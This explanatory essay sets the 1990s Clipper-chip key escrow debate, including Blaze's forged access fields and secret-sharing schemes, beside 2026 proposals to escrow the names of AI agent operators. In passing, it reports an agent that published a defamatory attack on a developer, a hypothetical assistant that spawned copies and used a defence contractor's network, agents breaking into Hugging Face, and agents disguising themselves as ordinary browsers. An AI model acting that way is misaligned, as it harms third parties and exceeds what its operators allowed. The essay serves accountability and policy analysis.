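# Key escrow in the 1990s and the lawful unmasking of AI agent operators

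## What unmasking an AI agent's operator means

Unmasking the operator of an AI agent means linking an agent that acts under a pseudonym to the legal identity of the person or organisation that runs it. Under proposals from 2026, a third party would keep the operator's name and disclose it only under a lawful order. The United States government tried a similar arrangement in the 1990s, when it wanted strong encryption that was acceptable to the police. Its plan, which began with the Clipper chip in 1993, was to keep copies of the keys that decrypt private conversations and release them under legal process.

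An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts by itself, such as by browsing, buying, writing code or sending messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts with whatever tools it has, observes the result and repeats. A chatbot interacts only with its user, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent also interacts with others, such as a flight-booking website, and so with people who never chose to deal with it.

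The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and is legally responsible for it. Many writers call the operator the "principal". The provider is the company that supplies the model or service on which the agent runs. One company can be both operator and provider. A hobbyist who runs an open model on a home computer may have no provider that can see what the agent does.

In most jurisdictions only a legal person, meaning a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises, can owe a duty or pay damages, according to a Solicitors Journal article on losses caused by agents. An agent is not a legal person, so the victim has to find somebody who is. It is harder to decide who that should be, since the model's developer, the provider and the user all contributed to what happened. In 2026 the regulator IMDA convened a group of Singapore lawyers, who discussed where the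 loss should fall when an agent departs from its instructions. IMDA calls that an open question. For automated contracts, the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has drafted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template that states can enact. It includes an article on attributing the actions of automated systems, though UNCITRAL acknowledges in a working paper that it may be difficult to trace what such a system does to the will of a particular party.

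A case from February 2026 illustrates what a victim can see. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published an 1,100-word attack on him. His post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reports that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and posted the attack eight hours in. That pattern is good evidence that software was producing the activity, but it does not show who instructed the software or what they told it to do. Nothing in the accounts led to an owner. Shambaugh asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if necessary, and to prove the connection by posting an agreed code from one of the agent's accounts.

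The operator did come forward, but anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and rotated between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. He denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh believed him, but the only evidence for the denial is the operator's own word.

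### The two links

A claim against an operator must link the action, such as an order, a post or a break-in, to a particular agent, and link that agent to the person or firm it was running for. Shambaugh had the first link but not the second.

The first link can fail too. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article, imagines a householder who lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the group at some point used a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved using the network. The article calls tying each AI action to a responsible human "thin identity", and compares it to the rules that make banks check who their customers are.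 This requires both links, because a mistake about which agent acted puts the blame on the wrong agent's operator.

Accounts, access tokens and internet addresses are weak evidence of who operates an agent or what else it has done. Chan and colleagues note that many accounts lead only to a pseudonymous internet user. An access token, the credential that lets software into a particular service, does not link the agent's actions there to its actions elsewhere. Internet addresses change, and several users may share one.

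Cryptographic signatures offer a firmer way to identify an agent. An encryption key is a long number that controls the scrambling and unscrambling of a message. Some keys come in pairs, one private and one public, which can be used for digital signatures. The signer's software combines the private key with a message to produce a short string, and anyone with the public key can check that the string matches the message and was made with the private key. If the message changes at all, the check fails. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of 30 leading agents up to the end of 2025 and found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signed its web requests this way.

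A signature proves only that somebody with the private key signed. Attaching a name to the key requires a certificate, which is a statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder, signed by a body that others trust. Browsers use certificates to confirm that a website controls its domain name. For agents, Reid and colleagues found mature technical standards but no widely trusted issuer. A certificate can also carry a pseudonym instead of a legal name, while the issuer keeps the real name on file.

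### A shop looks for a defendant

Technology companies have begun to let agents make purchases on a person's behalf, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* discusses who is responsible when such agents make errors. Deliberate fraud is easier to follow. Suppose a shop in Leeds sells headphones online at £90 a pair and, to save on postage, refunds anyone who sends a photograph of a broken pair. Over a week, a customer called heron-41 buys sixty pairs with prepaid cards, has them sent to a parcel-forwarding warehouse, and submits sixty photographs of cracked headbands. The shop refunds £5,400 before an employee notices that every photograph shows the same scratch on the same table.

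Heron-41 is an AI agent and never hid it. It signed each order, and its key came with a certificate from a registry of agents in Dublin. The certificate confirms that the registry has checked the identity of heron-41's operator, but doesn't name the operator. The name heron-41 is a pairwise pseudonym, an identifier that differs for each party the agent deals with. The agent uses a different name and key at the shop next door, so the two shops cannot match their records.

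For the first link, the shop tests the sixty signatures against the public key, and all of them match. Some doubt remains, because a thief may have copied the key, or several copies of the agent may have shared it. But the shop can show that the orders and the refund claims came from one source.

For the second link it has to go to others, and each of them holds a different piece.

| | Has | Lacks |
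|---|---|---|
| Shop | The signed orders, the photographs, the warehouse address, the pseudonym and its key | The operator's name, and probably the provider's |
| Provider | The account that paid for the model, and logs of the instructions and replies | Any word of the shop's loss; proof that the account holder's name is real; whatever the agent did on other companies' models |
| Registry | The legal name it checked, and the pseudonyms that go with it | What heron-41 bought, and what it did afterwards |
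| Court | What the shop puts in its claim | Everything else, until it orders somebody to produce it |

The registry's rules forbid it to tell the shop anything without a court order, so the shop goes to court. The court must follow due process, the procedure that a state owes people before it takes something from them. This usually includes an independent judge, stated grounds, and notice with a chance to answer. The judge considers whether the signatures and photographs amount to a serious claim. The registry may have to pass on a warning to heron-41's operator, who can object through a lawyer while still unnamed. If the judge is satisfied, the order goes to Dublin, the registry opens its file, and the shop learns that the operator is a consultant in Toronto.

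It now has a defendant but is still far from recovering its money. The consultant may answer that he told the agent to buy headphones for resale and that the agent made up the photographs on its own. The case would then depend entirely on the question that IMDA left open. Or he may say that he has never run an agent and that somebody used his passport to register one. He would then be a straw operator, a real person whose verified identity someone else has borrowed, bought or stolen.

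### Why operators keep their names back

Arbel and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, everyone who makes or uses an agent would prefer its actions to be hard to trace. Fraudsters have an obvious motive, but the others run some risk of liability too. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a shell company.

Honest agents also have a reason to prove what they are, because many websites turn away agents that only declare it. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular sites twice at nearly the same moment, once as an ordinary browser and once as a visitor that differed only in announcing itself as ChatGPT's agent. Of these sites, 21% refused the announced agent, while 0.5% refused a visitor that announced itself as Firefox. They also sent a provider's genuine agent,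 from an address the provider had published, to pages that had refused their imitation of it, and it could load 77% of them. Disguise works too, and six of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

Proving that a visitor is a particular agent need not reveal its user, but it can help others work out who the user is. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that sees a browser learns that someone looked at flights, but services that can link the agent's activities to each other and to a person learn about the medical condition and the interview. Chan and colleagues add the examples of whistleblowers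 and people at risk of having their home address published, and conclude that some uses of agents should not require a bound identity.

Most sellers of agent-identity products want no agent to be anonymous, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of China's national system. The paper instead proposes hiding the operator's name from all business parties and keeping it available to a lawful authority.

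### Escrowed keys and escrowed names

The usual word for such an arrangement is escrow. In ordinary commerce a buyer leaves money with a third party, who passes it on once the seller has delivered. Cryptographers took over the word for secrets: somebody leaves a secret with an escrow holder, who may release it only on stated conditions. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) use it in this sense when they propose data escrows for the names behind agents, with disclosure through due process if an agent does harm. (Tracing can succeed without any of this: the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 did in the end lead back to OpenAI.)

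When two people make an encrypted telephone call, their devices share a session key, which they create for that call and discard when it ends. Anyone who obtains the session key can decrypt a recording of the call. In key escrow, the escrow holder has either the session key or another key that can be used to recover it. In identity escrow, the secret is a person's name instead, and the holder can identify who uses a pseudonym.

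Key escrow exposes what people said, while identity escrow exposes who acted. Police officers who want to listen to an encrypted call usually already have a suspect and a telephone line, and need to know what was said. The shop in Leeds already has the text of sixty orders and needs to know who was behind them. A released key also exposes whoever was on the other end of the line, who may not be under suspicion, whereas a released name exposes the operator. If a key leaks, the user can change it, although old recordings stay readable, but the consultant in Toronto cannot change his identity if his name leaks.

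Identity and content are not perfectly separate. Once a name is attached to a long record of what an agent did, the record reads like a diary, as it would for Flanagan's traveller. Where the court sends its order also matters. The registry can produce only a name and some pseudonyms, but the provider has instructions and replies in its logs, so an order to the provider could reveal both who acted and what they said.

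### Technical, jurisdictional and abuse problems

The objections to escrowed keys fall into three families, and the shop's case has an opening for each.

Technical problems concern whether the mechanism works and what new weaknesses it creates. A registry holding the names of a million operators is a valuable target for hackers. The people with the most to hide may not register. Reid and colleagues observe that a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer. They also observe that without identities, an agent can cheat one party and then appear to the next as a new agent. Straw operators are another technical problem, because the registry can release only the name it was given.

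Jurisdictional problems concern which country's orders the registry must follow. The shop is in England, the registry in Ireland and the operator in Canada, and although these countries have similar courts, a judge in Leeds cannot simply command a company in Dublin. The registry might equally receive a demand from a government that wants to know which of its citizens used an agent to circulate a banned article.

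Abuse occurs when people who can lawfully obtain the secret use it for another purpose. A clerk at the registry could look up a name as a favour to a friend. A legislature could allow unmasking for terrorism and extend it a few years later to unpaid fines, a drift known as function creep. Private parties could abuse the process too. For example, a shop that suspects heron-41 of collecting its prices for a competitor could falsely report fraud to find out who sent the agent.

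## The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1994

In 1992 AT&T announced a box that plugged in between the handset and base of an ordinary telephone and encrypted the call. The boxes at the two ends agreed on a session key, digitized the speech and encrypted it with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher the US government had approved for unclassified data. Police would have had no practical way to follow the conversation, even with a court order. Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time and later found the best-known flaw in the government's key escrow plan, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government feared criminals would buy the boxes. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codemaking and codebreaking agency, hurriedly designed a replacement for DES that would let the government decrypt wiretapped calls. The government persuaded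 AT&T to use it and agreed to buy a large number of the new boxes, which sold for more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES models.

The government could not order companies to do this, because no US law prevented Americans from encrypting whatever they liked. It relied on export controls instead. The law treated encryption as a munition, and a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Even someone who offered free encryption software for download needed a licence. Companies that sold to the world market therefore had good reason to leave strong encryption out of their products. Products that used the new system were partly exempt. According to Denning and Smid's *Key Escrowing Today* (1994), most foreign customers could buy products with escrowed keys after an initial review.

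The Clinton administration announced the plan on 16 April 1993. In February 1994 the Commerce Department approved it as a federal standard, and the department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) covers voice, fax and computer data sent over telephone lines, and is voluntary for government and business.

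### Inside the chip

The centrepiece was the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant component that encrypted with a cipher called Skipjack. Skipjack encrypts 64 bits at a time under an 80-bit key. Trying every possible key would take about 17 million times as many attempts as with DES, which has a 56-bit key.

The NSA designed Skipjack and kept it secret. Denning and Smid explain that anyone who had the cipher could have built devices that used its strong encryption without escrow. Secrecy also kept independent cryptographers from looking for weaknesses, as they had with DES. The government instead let five outside experts examine Skipjack. They found no significant risk that anyone would break it in the next 30 to 40 years, according to an index of Clipper documents kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group.

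The system used three keys of 80 bits each:

- The session key, new for each call, encrypted the conversation.
- The unit key belonged to a single chip and never changed. The chip used it only to encrypt copies of session keys. The government kept the unit key of every chip, in two halves.
- The family key was the same in all chips that could communicate with each other.

Before a chip encrypted anything, it produced a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or access field. The block held the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum. A checksum is a short number computed from other data that usually no longer matches if the data change. The chip then encrypted the whole block with the family key and sent it along with the call.

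Only a wiretapper needed the access field, since the devices at both ends of a call already had the session key. Users therefore had a reason to leave it out. To prevent this, the designers built the chips so that none would decrypt a call until it had received an access field with a valid checksum. NIST's standard calls the checksum the "escrow authenticator" and gives its purpose as ensuring that nobody has modified, deleted or replaced the field.

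### One wiretap, from the line to the speech

Denning and Smid describe how an authorised wiretap would work. An investigator obtains a court order and takes it to the telephone company, which passes the suspect's calls to a monitoring room over a leased line. The investigator hears noise instead of speech and connects the line to a decrypt processor, a personal computer with a special circuit board. The processor decrypts the access fields from both ends of the call with the family key and displays the serial numbers of both chips.

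Each chip's serial number never changed, so anyone with a working processor and access to a line could recognise the chip from one call to the next without involving an escrow holder. Clipper split the key protecting what people said into two halves held in separate places, but it protected the serial number only with a key stored in every chip.

The agency then sends both escrow holders the serial number of the suspect's chip and a certificate that it has legal authority for the wiretap. Two officers from each holder take the right disks out of a safe and carry them by hand to the monitoring room. The processor combines the two halves into the unit key, uses the unit key to decrypt the session key, and uses the session key to decrypt the call.

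The halves combine by an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits position by position and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. Applying the same string twice restores the original. Suppose that keys had only four bits, and that exclusive-or also did the work of Skipjack:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the two halves into the unit key | 0110 with 1101 | 1011 |
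| Decrypt the session key found in the access field | 1110 with 1011 | 0101 |
| Decrypt a piece of the call | 1100 with 0101 | 1001 |

The holder who has 0110 learns nothing about the unit key from it. Any of the sixteen possible unit keys could be the right one, because for each there is exactly one other half that would produce it. Each real half was 80 bits long, as long as the unit key itself. If the designers had instead cut the key into two pieces of 40 bits, a dishonest holder would have needed to guess only the missing 40, which is about a trillion possibilities and within reach of a well-funded attacker. (Cryptographers already knew of threshold schemes, in which any few out of a larger number of holders can combine their shares, but Clipper required both halves.)

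One suspect's unit key is enough to decrypt both sides of the conversation. An early draft of the standard left open whether each direction could have its own session key. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) records a comment that the police should be able to hear both sides. NIST agreed that with two keys the police would need a court order for both parties or would hear only half the conversation, so it required the same key in both directions.

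Releasing a unit key also exposed calls outside the period of the wiretap. An industry organisation warned NIST that anyone with a chip's unit key could decrypt everything the chip had ever encrypted or would encrypt, and that the design could have prevented this. NIST replied that administrative procedures would control the use of unit keys and that future designs might add technical limits. In the meantime, an investigator was supposed to erase the key by the end of the authorised period and send confirmation to each holder.

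### Who held the halves

On 4 February 1994, Attorney General Janet Reno named the two escrow holders, NIST and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division, according to the Department of Justice's *ATTORNEY GENERAL MAKES KEY ESCROW ENCRYPTION ANNOUNCEMENTS* (1994). Both belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, the first agency due to use the system. NIST had also issued the standard, and its staff managed the escrow programme.

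Denning and Smid describe many precautions. The holders kept the halves encrypted on floppy disks, in two-lock safes that took two people to open, and logged each access. Officers from both holders had to be in the room while the manufacturer's staff programmed the chips. But both writers were insiders. Miles Smid managed the programme at NIST, and Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had been one of the five reviewers of Skipjack. They also say that they did not assess how well the safeguards worked. When they wrote, in September 1994, the holders had not yet released a key for a real investigation.

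The standard requires each half of the unit key to be independently generated and stored by an escrow holder. In practice, the holders supplied random numbers, and one workstation used these to generate the unit key and the first half, then calculated the second half from the two. The complete key therefore existed in one machine for a time, and the officers relied on each other's presence and on a program that erased the data afterwards. When a member of the public objected that the chip itself did not enforce two-party control, NIST agreed, writing that this had not been a design criterion and that administrative controls would have to provide it.

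### What the release procedures required

The Justice Department published the rules for releasing keys on the day of Reno's announcement, and Mike Godwin of the EFF circulated the full text in *doj_escrow_intercept.procedures (fwd)* (1994). There are three versions, for federal criminal wiretaps, for wiretaps under state law and for foreign-intelligence surveillance, and they differ little. The agency that wants a key must certify:

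- which agency is conducting the wiretap, and who is signing the certificate
- that it has the necessary legal authority, with a docket number or similar reference
- when that authority ends
- that the suspect is using escrowed encryption, and the serial number of the chip
- the serial number of the decrypt processor.

Each holder had to release its half when it received the certificate. In federal cases a government lawyer confirmed the certificate in writing, but only afterwards, as soon as practicable. Under state law the chief prosecutor responsible for the wiretap had to make the request. The rules did not require anyone to show the holders the court order. A holder could see that the form was complete and cited a docket number, but had no duty to find out whether a judge had signed an order.

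In each federal case, the Justice Department had to establish that the authority for the wiretap existed, that only the authorised agency used the key, and that the agency's ability to decrypt ended on time. For state cases, the rules provided only that it "may" inquire. These checks could detect an abuse but would come too late to prevent it, and the department that made them also oversaw the FBI.

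All three versions end with a paragraph, which a draft of September 1993 already contained, on the person whose calls the government intercepts. The procedures "do not create, and are not intended to create, any substantive rights" for that person, and a breach of them is no ground for excluding lawfully acquired evidence. The paragraph takes away no right that comes from elsewhere, so a defendant could still argue that the wiretap itself was unlawful. A critic on a mailing list, in *KEY ESCROW PROCEDURES* (1993), called it the most ominous paragraph of all and went too far in reading it as revoking rights to privacy and due process. But if a holder released a key on a defective certificate, or an investigator kept one after the wiretap ended, the procedures gave the wiretapped person no enforceable right. They also did not require anyone to tell that person about the release.

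Part of the reason is that wiretaps are useless once the suspect knows about them. A warning does less harm when the purpose is to unmask someone for something already done. The registry in Dublin could warn heron-41's operator first because the signed orders and the photographs would still be there afterwards. An escrow of names can therefore offer a right to be heard in advance, which an escrow of keys for live calls could not.

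### The public comments

NIST had invited comments on the proposed standard in July 1993 and received them from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Nearly all of the industry organisations and individuals opposed the standard. The table lists the most common objections and one important objection that few people raised.

| Objection | Industry organisations | Individuals | NIST's reply |
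|---|---|---|---|
| The public has not seen how the escrow will work | 19 | 213 | The Attorney General settles that separately from the technical standard |
| This may be a first step towards banning other encryption | 5 | 200 | The standard is voluntary, and the administration will not propose such a law |
| The system may infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 | The holders will release keys only for lawful wiretaps |
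| The cipher is secret, so nobody can evaluate it | 15 | 193 | Secrecy stops people from building devices without escrow |
| Criminals are unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 | The administration wants to make escrowed devices widespread |

Many of the comments from individuals came through a campaign by the EFF, which collected 225 of the 298 comments from industry and individuals by electronic mail and forwarded them. Most repeated the EFF's own points, so the numbers are a poor measure of public opinion. A Time/CNN poll of March 1994 found 80% of respondents against the chip, but the EFF's index also lists this poll, and the EFF was not a neutral compiler.

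Seven federal organisations also complained about missing details, so that complaint does not depend on the campaign. During the comment period, the government had not named the key holders or settled the procedures for releasing keys. A member of NIST's advisory board on privacy and security called the notice "content-free". NIST answered that the law did not require public comment on such matters. As a result, the public could formally comment on the cipher and the field lengths, but never on who should hold the keys or when they should release them.

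NIST did not really answer the objection about criminals. It replied that it hoped escrowed devices would become so common that criminals would use them too. That depended on people buying the devices, and AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the chip. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run, however many people used it.

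On the day it announced the standard, NIST acknowledged that the vast majority of comments were negative. Its deputy director, Raymond Kammer, said many came from people who misunderstood or did not believe the promise that the standard would stay voluntary. In response to the comments, NIST made some technical changes, including the single session key and an explicit requirement for two key halves, but it kept the secret cipher and the government escrow holders.

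### Blaze's experiments

Most critics had to argue from principle because the design was secret, but Blaze got hold of the hardware. The NSA had sent a group to Bell Laboratories to answer questions, and Blaze and his colleague Steve Bellovin posted a factual summary of the meeting online. The agency then invited Blaze to its headquarters, gave him samples of a plug-in laptop card called Tessera, and agreed that he could publish whatever he found. The card was meant for encrypting email and files, and it contained Capstone, a more advanced relative of Clipper that used the same access field. Blaze could connect the card to his computer and send it any data he liked.

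*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes simple tests on the card to find out how the devices forced people to send the access field. The card rejected a valid field if Blaze flipped any single bit of it. It also rejected a valid field left over from an earlier session key. When he kept the session key but generated a new initialization vector, a number that starts off each encryption, every part of the field changed.

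From this he worked out that the checksum depended on the session key, the initialization vector and the rest of the field. The receiving chip had all of these, so it could calculate the checksum and compare it with the one in the field. But it did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not decrypt the copy of the session key inside the field to see whether it was the right one. It also could not tell whether the serial number was the sender's, so the 16-bit checksum was its only check on the field.

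Blaze could not choose the checksum, because the access field was encrypted with the family key, which he did not have. But he could generate 128 random bits and offer them to his own card as an access field. The card would decrypt them with the family key into other random bits and compare 16 of those with the correct checksum. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so the two would match once in 65,536 tries on average.

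Each try took about 38 milliseconds on the prototype card, so an average search took about 42 minutes. Half of all searches would succeed within about 29 minutes, but roughly one in seven would take longer than 83 minutes. The work is easy to split among cards, and Blaze estimated that 60 cards would find a match in less than 45 seconds.

A figure of 28 minutes also circulated in 1994. Bellovin (1994), in *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack*, got it by assuming 32,768 tries at 50 milliseconds each. That is half of 65,536, which would be the right average for searching a list with exactly one match, but random strings may include no match or several. Blaze's final paper uses 65,536 tries and the faster time he had measured.

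### What a rogue device could do

Someone with a forged field could use Skipjack to communicate with an ordinary, unmodified device, and the government could not read the messages. The receiving chip would accept the field and decrypt as usual. A wiretapper who decrypted the field with the family key would find a valid checksum, but the serial number and the encrypted session key would be random bits. The police could not make a useful request to the escrow holders, because there are about 4.3 billion possible serial numbers and a random one would most likely match no chip, or occasionally a stranger's chip.

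Blaze tested this in a small program that encrypted stored files. The search ran in the background for 30 to 50 minutes, and otherwise the program worked exactly like a compliant one. He pointed out that a rogue version needed little more than a change of software. One skilled person could write the software and distribute it over the internet, and others could install it without understanding it.

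He also found easier methods for two people who both wanted to avoid escrow. The receiver's chip could generate an access field and feed it back to itself, so the sender never had to transmit one. The two chips' initialization vectors would then differ, but in a common encryption mode this garbles only the first block, and the sender could put a dummy block there. These methods required no search, but both parties had to cooperate. The forged field is more damaging because one person can use it without the other's knowledge.

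### The government's answer

NIST replied on 2 June 1994, before Blaze had finished his paper. Its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* correctly argues that the attack does not weaken the protection of users, as Blaze had written himself. If the escrow feature fails, the conversation is at least as secure as before. NIST also argued that 28 minutes, the figure in Blaze's draft, was far too long to wait for a telephone call to connect. It wrote that government researchers had known that users could defeat the access feature, and had accepted this because it would take substantial time and trouble. According to NIST, people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption.

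The government was right about telephones. Denning and Smid add that the AT&T box had no connection for testing access fields, and that it abandoned a call if it didn't receive a valid field quickly. Blaze agreed that his attack was of little use for live calls, which he thought were perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. But the Tessera card was for email and files, where a delay of 42 minutes, or 45 seconds with more cards, may not matter. In July 1994, Vice President Al Gore told Representative Maria Cantwell, in a letter listed in the EFF's index, that the administration would limit the standard to voice calls.

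The argument about simpler alternatives also weakens the case for escrow itself. If anyone with something to hide would choose another device, the escrow would mainly collect everyone else's keys, as the commenters had said the year before. Besides, a second layer of encryption works only if both people have it, whereas a forged field works with anyone who owns a standard device.

Blaze considered several repairs, and each had a drawback. If a card took two seconds to check a field, the search would take about 36 hours, but legitimate users would wait longer too. If a card locked itself after several bad fields, an attacker could disable it by sending it noise. A 32-bit checksum would have lengthened the search with one card to about five years, but the 128-bit field had no room for it. The government could have made room by lengthening the field, which would have meant redesigning much of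 the system, or by storing only 64 bits of the encrypted session key, which would have left wiretappers to find the other 16 by trial.

The NSA eventually chose a simpler measure. According to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the production card, renamed Fortezza, reset itself after ten bad fields, which lengthened the average search only to 46 minutes.

### Well formed but not genuine

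The receiving chip could check that an access field was well formed, but not that it was genuine. To confirm that a wiretapper could use the field, the chip would have had to decrypt the escrowed copy of the session key with the sender's unit key and compare the result with the session key in use. But if chips had each other's unit keys, every device could decrypt the escrowed session keys of every other. The chip therefore checked only a 16-bit checksum, which anybody could match in less than an hour by trying random values.

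A longer checksum would have stopped the guessing, but a valid field would still have proved only that its maker had the family key. Every chip contained that key, and Denning and Smid concede that someone who knew the key, Skipjack and the method for making access fields could build devices that worked with legitimate ones in real time. Only the chip's tamper-resistant casing prevented this. NIST estimated that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to defeat the casing.

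An agent registry's certificates have an advantage here, because the registry never needs to share its signing key. The shop in Leeds can check a certificate without being able to forge one, and nobody can find a valid signature by trying random strings. But like the receiving chip, the shop can't tell whether the escrowed secret is genuine, since a certificate issued to a straw operator would pass the same check.

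## Splitting the key among several holders, 1992 to 1996

Each Clipper unit key was split between two holders, and the police needed both halves. If either holder lost its half or refused to release it, the police could not decrypt a lawful wiretap. NIST could have given each holder a complete key, but then either one could have betrayed the user without the other's help. *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption* (Oldehoeft and Branstad, 1994) describes several other designs, which speakers presented at the workshop on 10 June 1994, eight days after NIST had answered Blaze. Many of the designs cryptographers published in these years rely on a mathematical technique from 1979.

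### Any two out of three

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their papers so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, for every group of five there must be a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys.

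Adi Shamir, a cryptographer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised a method that uses arithmetic instead of locks. It divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them are enough to calculate it, while k − 1 leave every possible value equally likely. For k = 2, it uses the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not.

Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The dealer, who divides the secret, picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line 11 + 5x. All calculations are modulo 17, meaning they keep only the remainder after division by 17. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, and each holder gets the height at another point.

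| Holder | 11 + 5x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | 9 |

Holders 2 and 3 have the values 4 and 9, so the line rises by 5 per step. Two steps back from 4 is −6, which is 11 modulo 17. Holders 1 and 2 have 16 and 4, a change of −12, which is also 5 modulo 17, and one step back from 16 is 11. Holders 1 and 3 have 16 and 9, a change of −7 over two steps. This is 10 modulo 17, so the slope is again 5 and the secret is 11.

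Without another share, holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 16 at x = 1. If the secret were 3, the slope would be 13, and if it were 0, the slope would be 16. Each of the seventeen possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so holder 1 learns nothing about the secret from the share. If the scheme used ordinary numbers instead of remainders, with a positive slope, holder 1 would know that the secret was less than 16.

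To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line, and for larger k a polynomial with k − 1 random coefficients. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a prime number larger than the key. Shamir recommends setting n to 2k − 1, as in 2-of-3 or 3-of-5, because the holders can then recover the key after losing k − 1 shares, and the key stays secret if a thief gets k − 1 shares.

The dealer can also replace the shares without changing the secret by drawing a new line from the same starting point. With the line 11 + 9x, the shares become 3, 12 and 4. A thief who stole holder 1's old share of 16 and then holder 2's new share of 12 would calculate the secret as 3 instead of 11.

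### Shares that the holders can check

Shamir's scheme assumes that the dealer, who splits the key, is honest. In Clipper the government made the keys, so the holders had no reason to doubt their halves, but users had to trust the workstation that produced the keys. Silvio Micali, a computer scientist at MIT, wanted users to make their own keys. A criminal could then hand out random numbers as shares, and the holders would find out only when they tried to combine the shares for a court.

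Micali (1993), in *Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems*, presented at a conference in 1992, solves this for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key but only the matching private key decrypts it. Under Micali's plan, a directory of everyone's public keys would accept a public key only after every escrow holder had confirmed that it had a valid piece of the private key.

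One version uses powers. Everyone agrees on a prime number and a base, say 23 and 5. A user's private key is a number S, and the public key is 5 to the power S, modulo 23. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to get from the public key back to S. Adding private numbers multiplies the corresponding public ones, which makes it possible to check the pieces. Micali's example has five holders, but this one uses three. The user picks the numbers 3, 7 and 9 at random and uses their sum as the private key.

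| | Private piece | Public piece |
|---|---|---|
| Holder A | 3 | 10 |
| Holder B | 7 | 17 |
| Holder C | 9 | 11 |
| Whole key | 19 (the sum) | 7 (the product, modulo 23) |

Holder B raises 5 to the power 7, gets 17, and signs a statement that it has the private piece matching 17. If the user had given it 8 instead, the result would have been 16, and B would have refused to sign. The directory then multiplies 10, 17 and 11 and gets the public key, 7, which confirms that the three pieces add up to the private key. Only the user has the private key, 19, until a court order brings the pieces together. Micali's version in which all holders must contribute their pieces needs no special hardware or secret cipher, and he also describes variants in which a majority is enough.

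Micali answered the objection that criminals would avoid escrow. If the state banned other systems, it could at least convict criminals for using them, as it convicted Al Capone of tax evasion. If it allowed other systems, criminals would have to distribute their keys without the directory and find equipment outside the mass market, which would be a lot of trouble for two or three people discussing their first crime. Police who tapped a suspect's line and still could not decrypt it would also learn that the suspect was using another system.

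### A second key inside the first

By August 1994, the US government had acquired a licence to Micali's technology. That month, Kilian and Leighton (1994) showed in *Failsafe Key Escrow* how criminals could use the official directory to avoid escrow. Joseph Kilian of NEC found the flaw, and Tom Leighton, a mathematician at MIT, designed the repair.

The attack exploits the user's freedom to choose the key. An RSA public key, for example, consists of a modulus and an exponent, and the exponent can be almost any number. A criminal can therefore create an ordinary RSA key whose exponent is also a public key for a different system, and escrow the RSA key correctly. Kilian and Leighton call the second public key a shadow key. An accomplice finds the exponent in the directory and encrypts a message with it. The accomplice can then encrypt the result again with the official key, so that it looks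 normal.

The holders' checks all succeed because they have the private key that matches the official public key. With that key, the police can remove the outer layer of encryption but not the inner one. The directory lets the two criminals communicate this way without ever meeting or exchanging anything in private, which Micali had expected it to prevent.

Keys based on powers leave less room to hide a shadow key, since the user cannot choose his public key directly. He can still try private keys until a few digits of the public key match part of the shadow key, and repeat this with several official keys until they hold all of it. Micali had proposed giving each user many keys, one for each period of time, so that a court could limit a wiretap to certain dates, but the extra keys would also give criminals more room to hide a shadow key.

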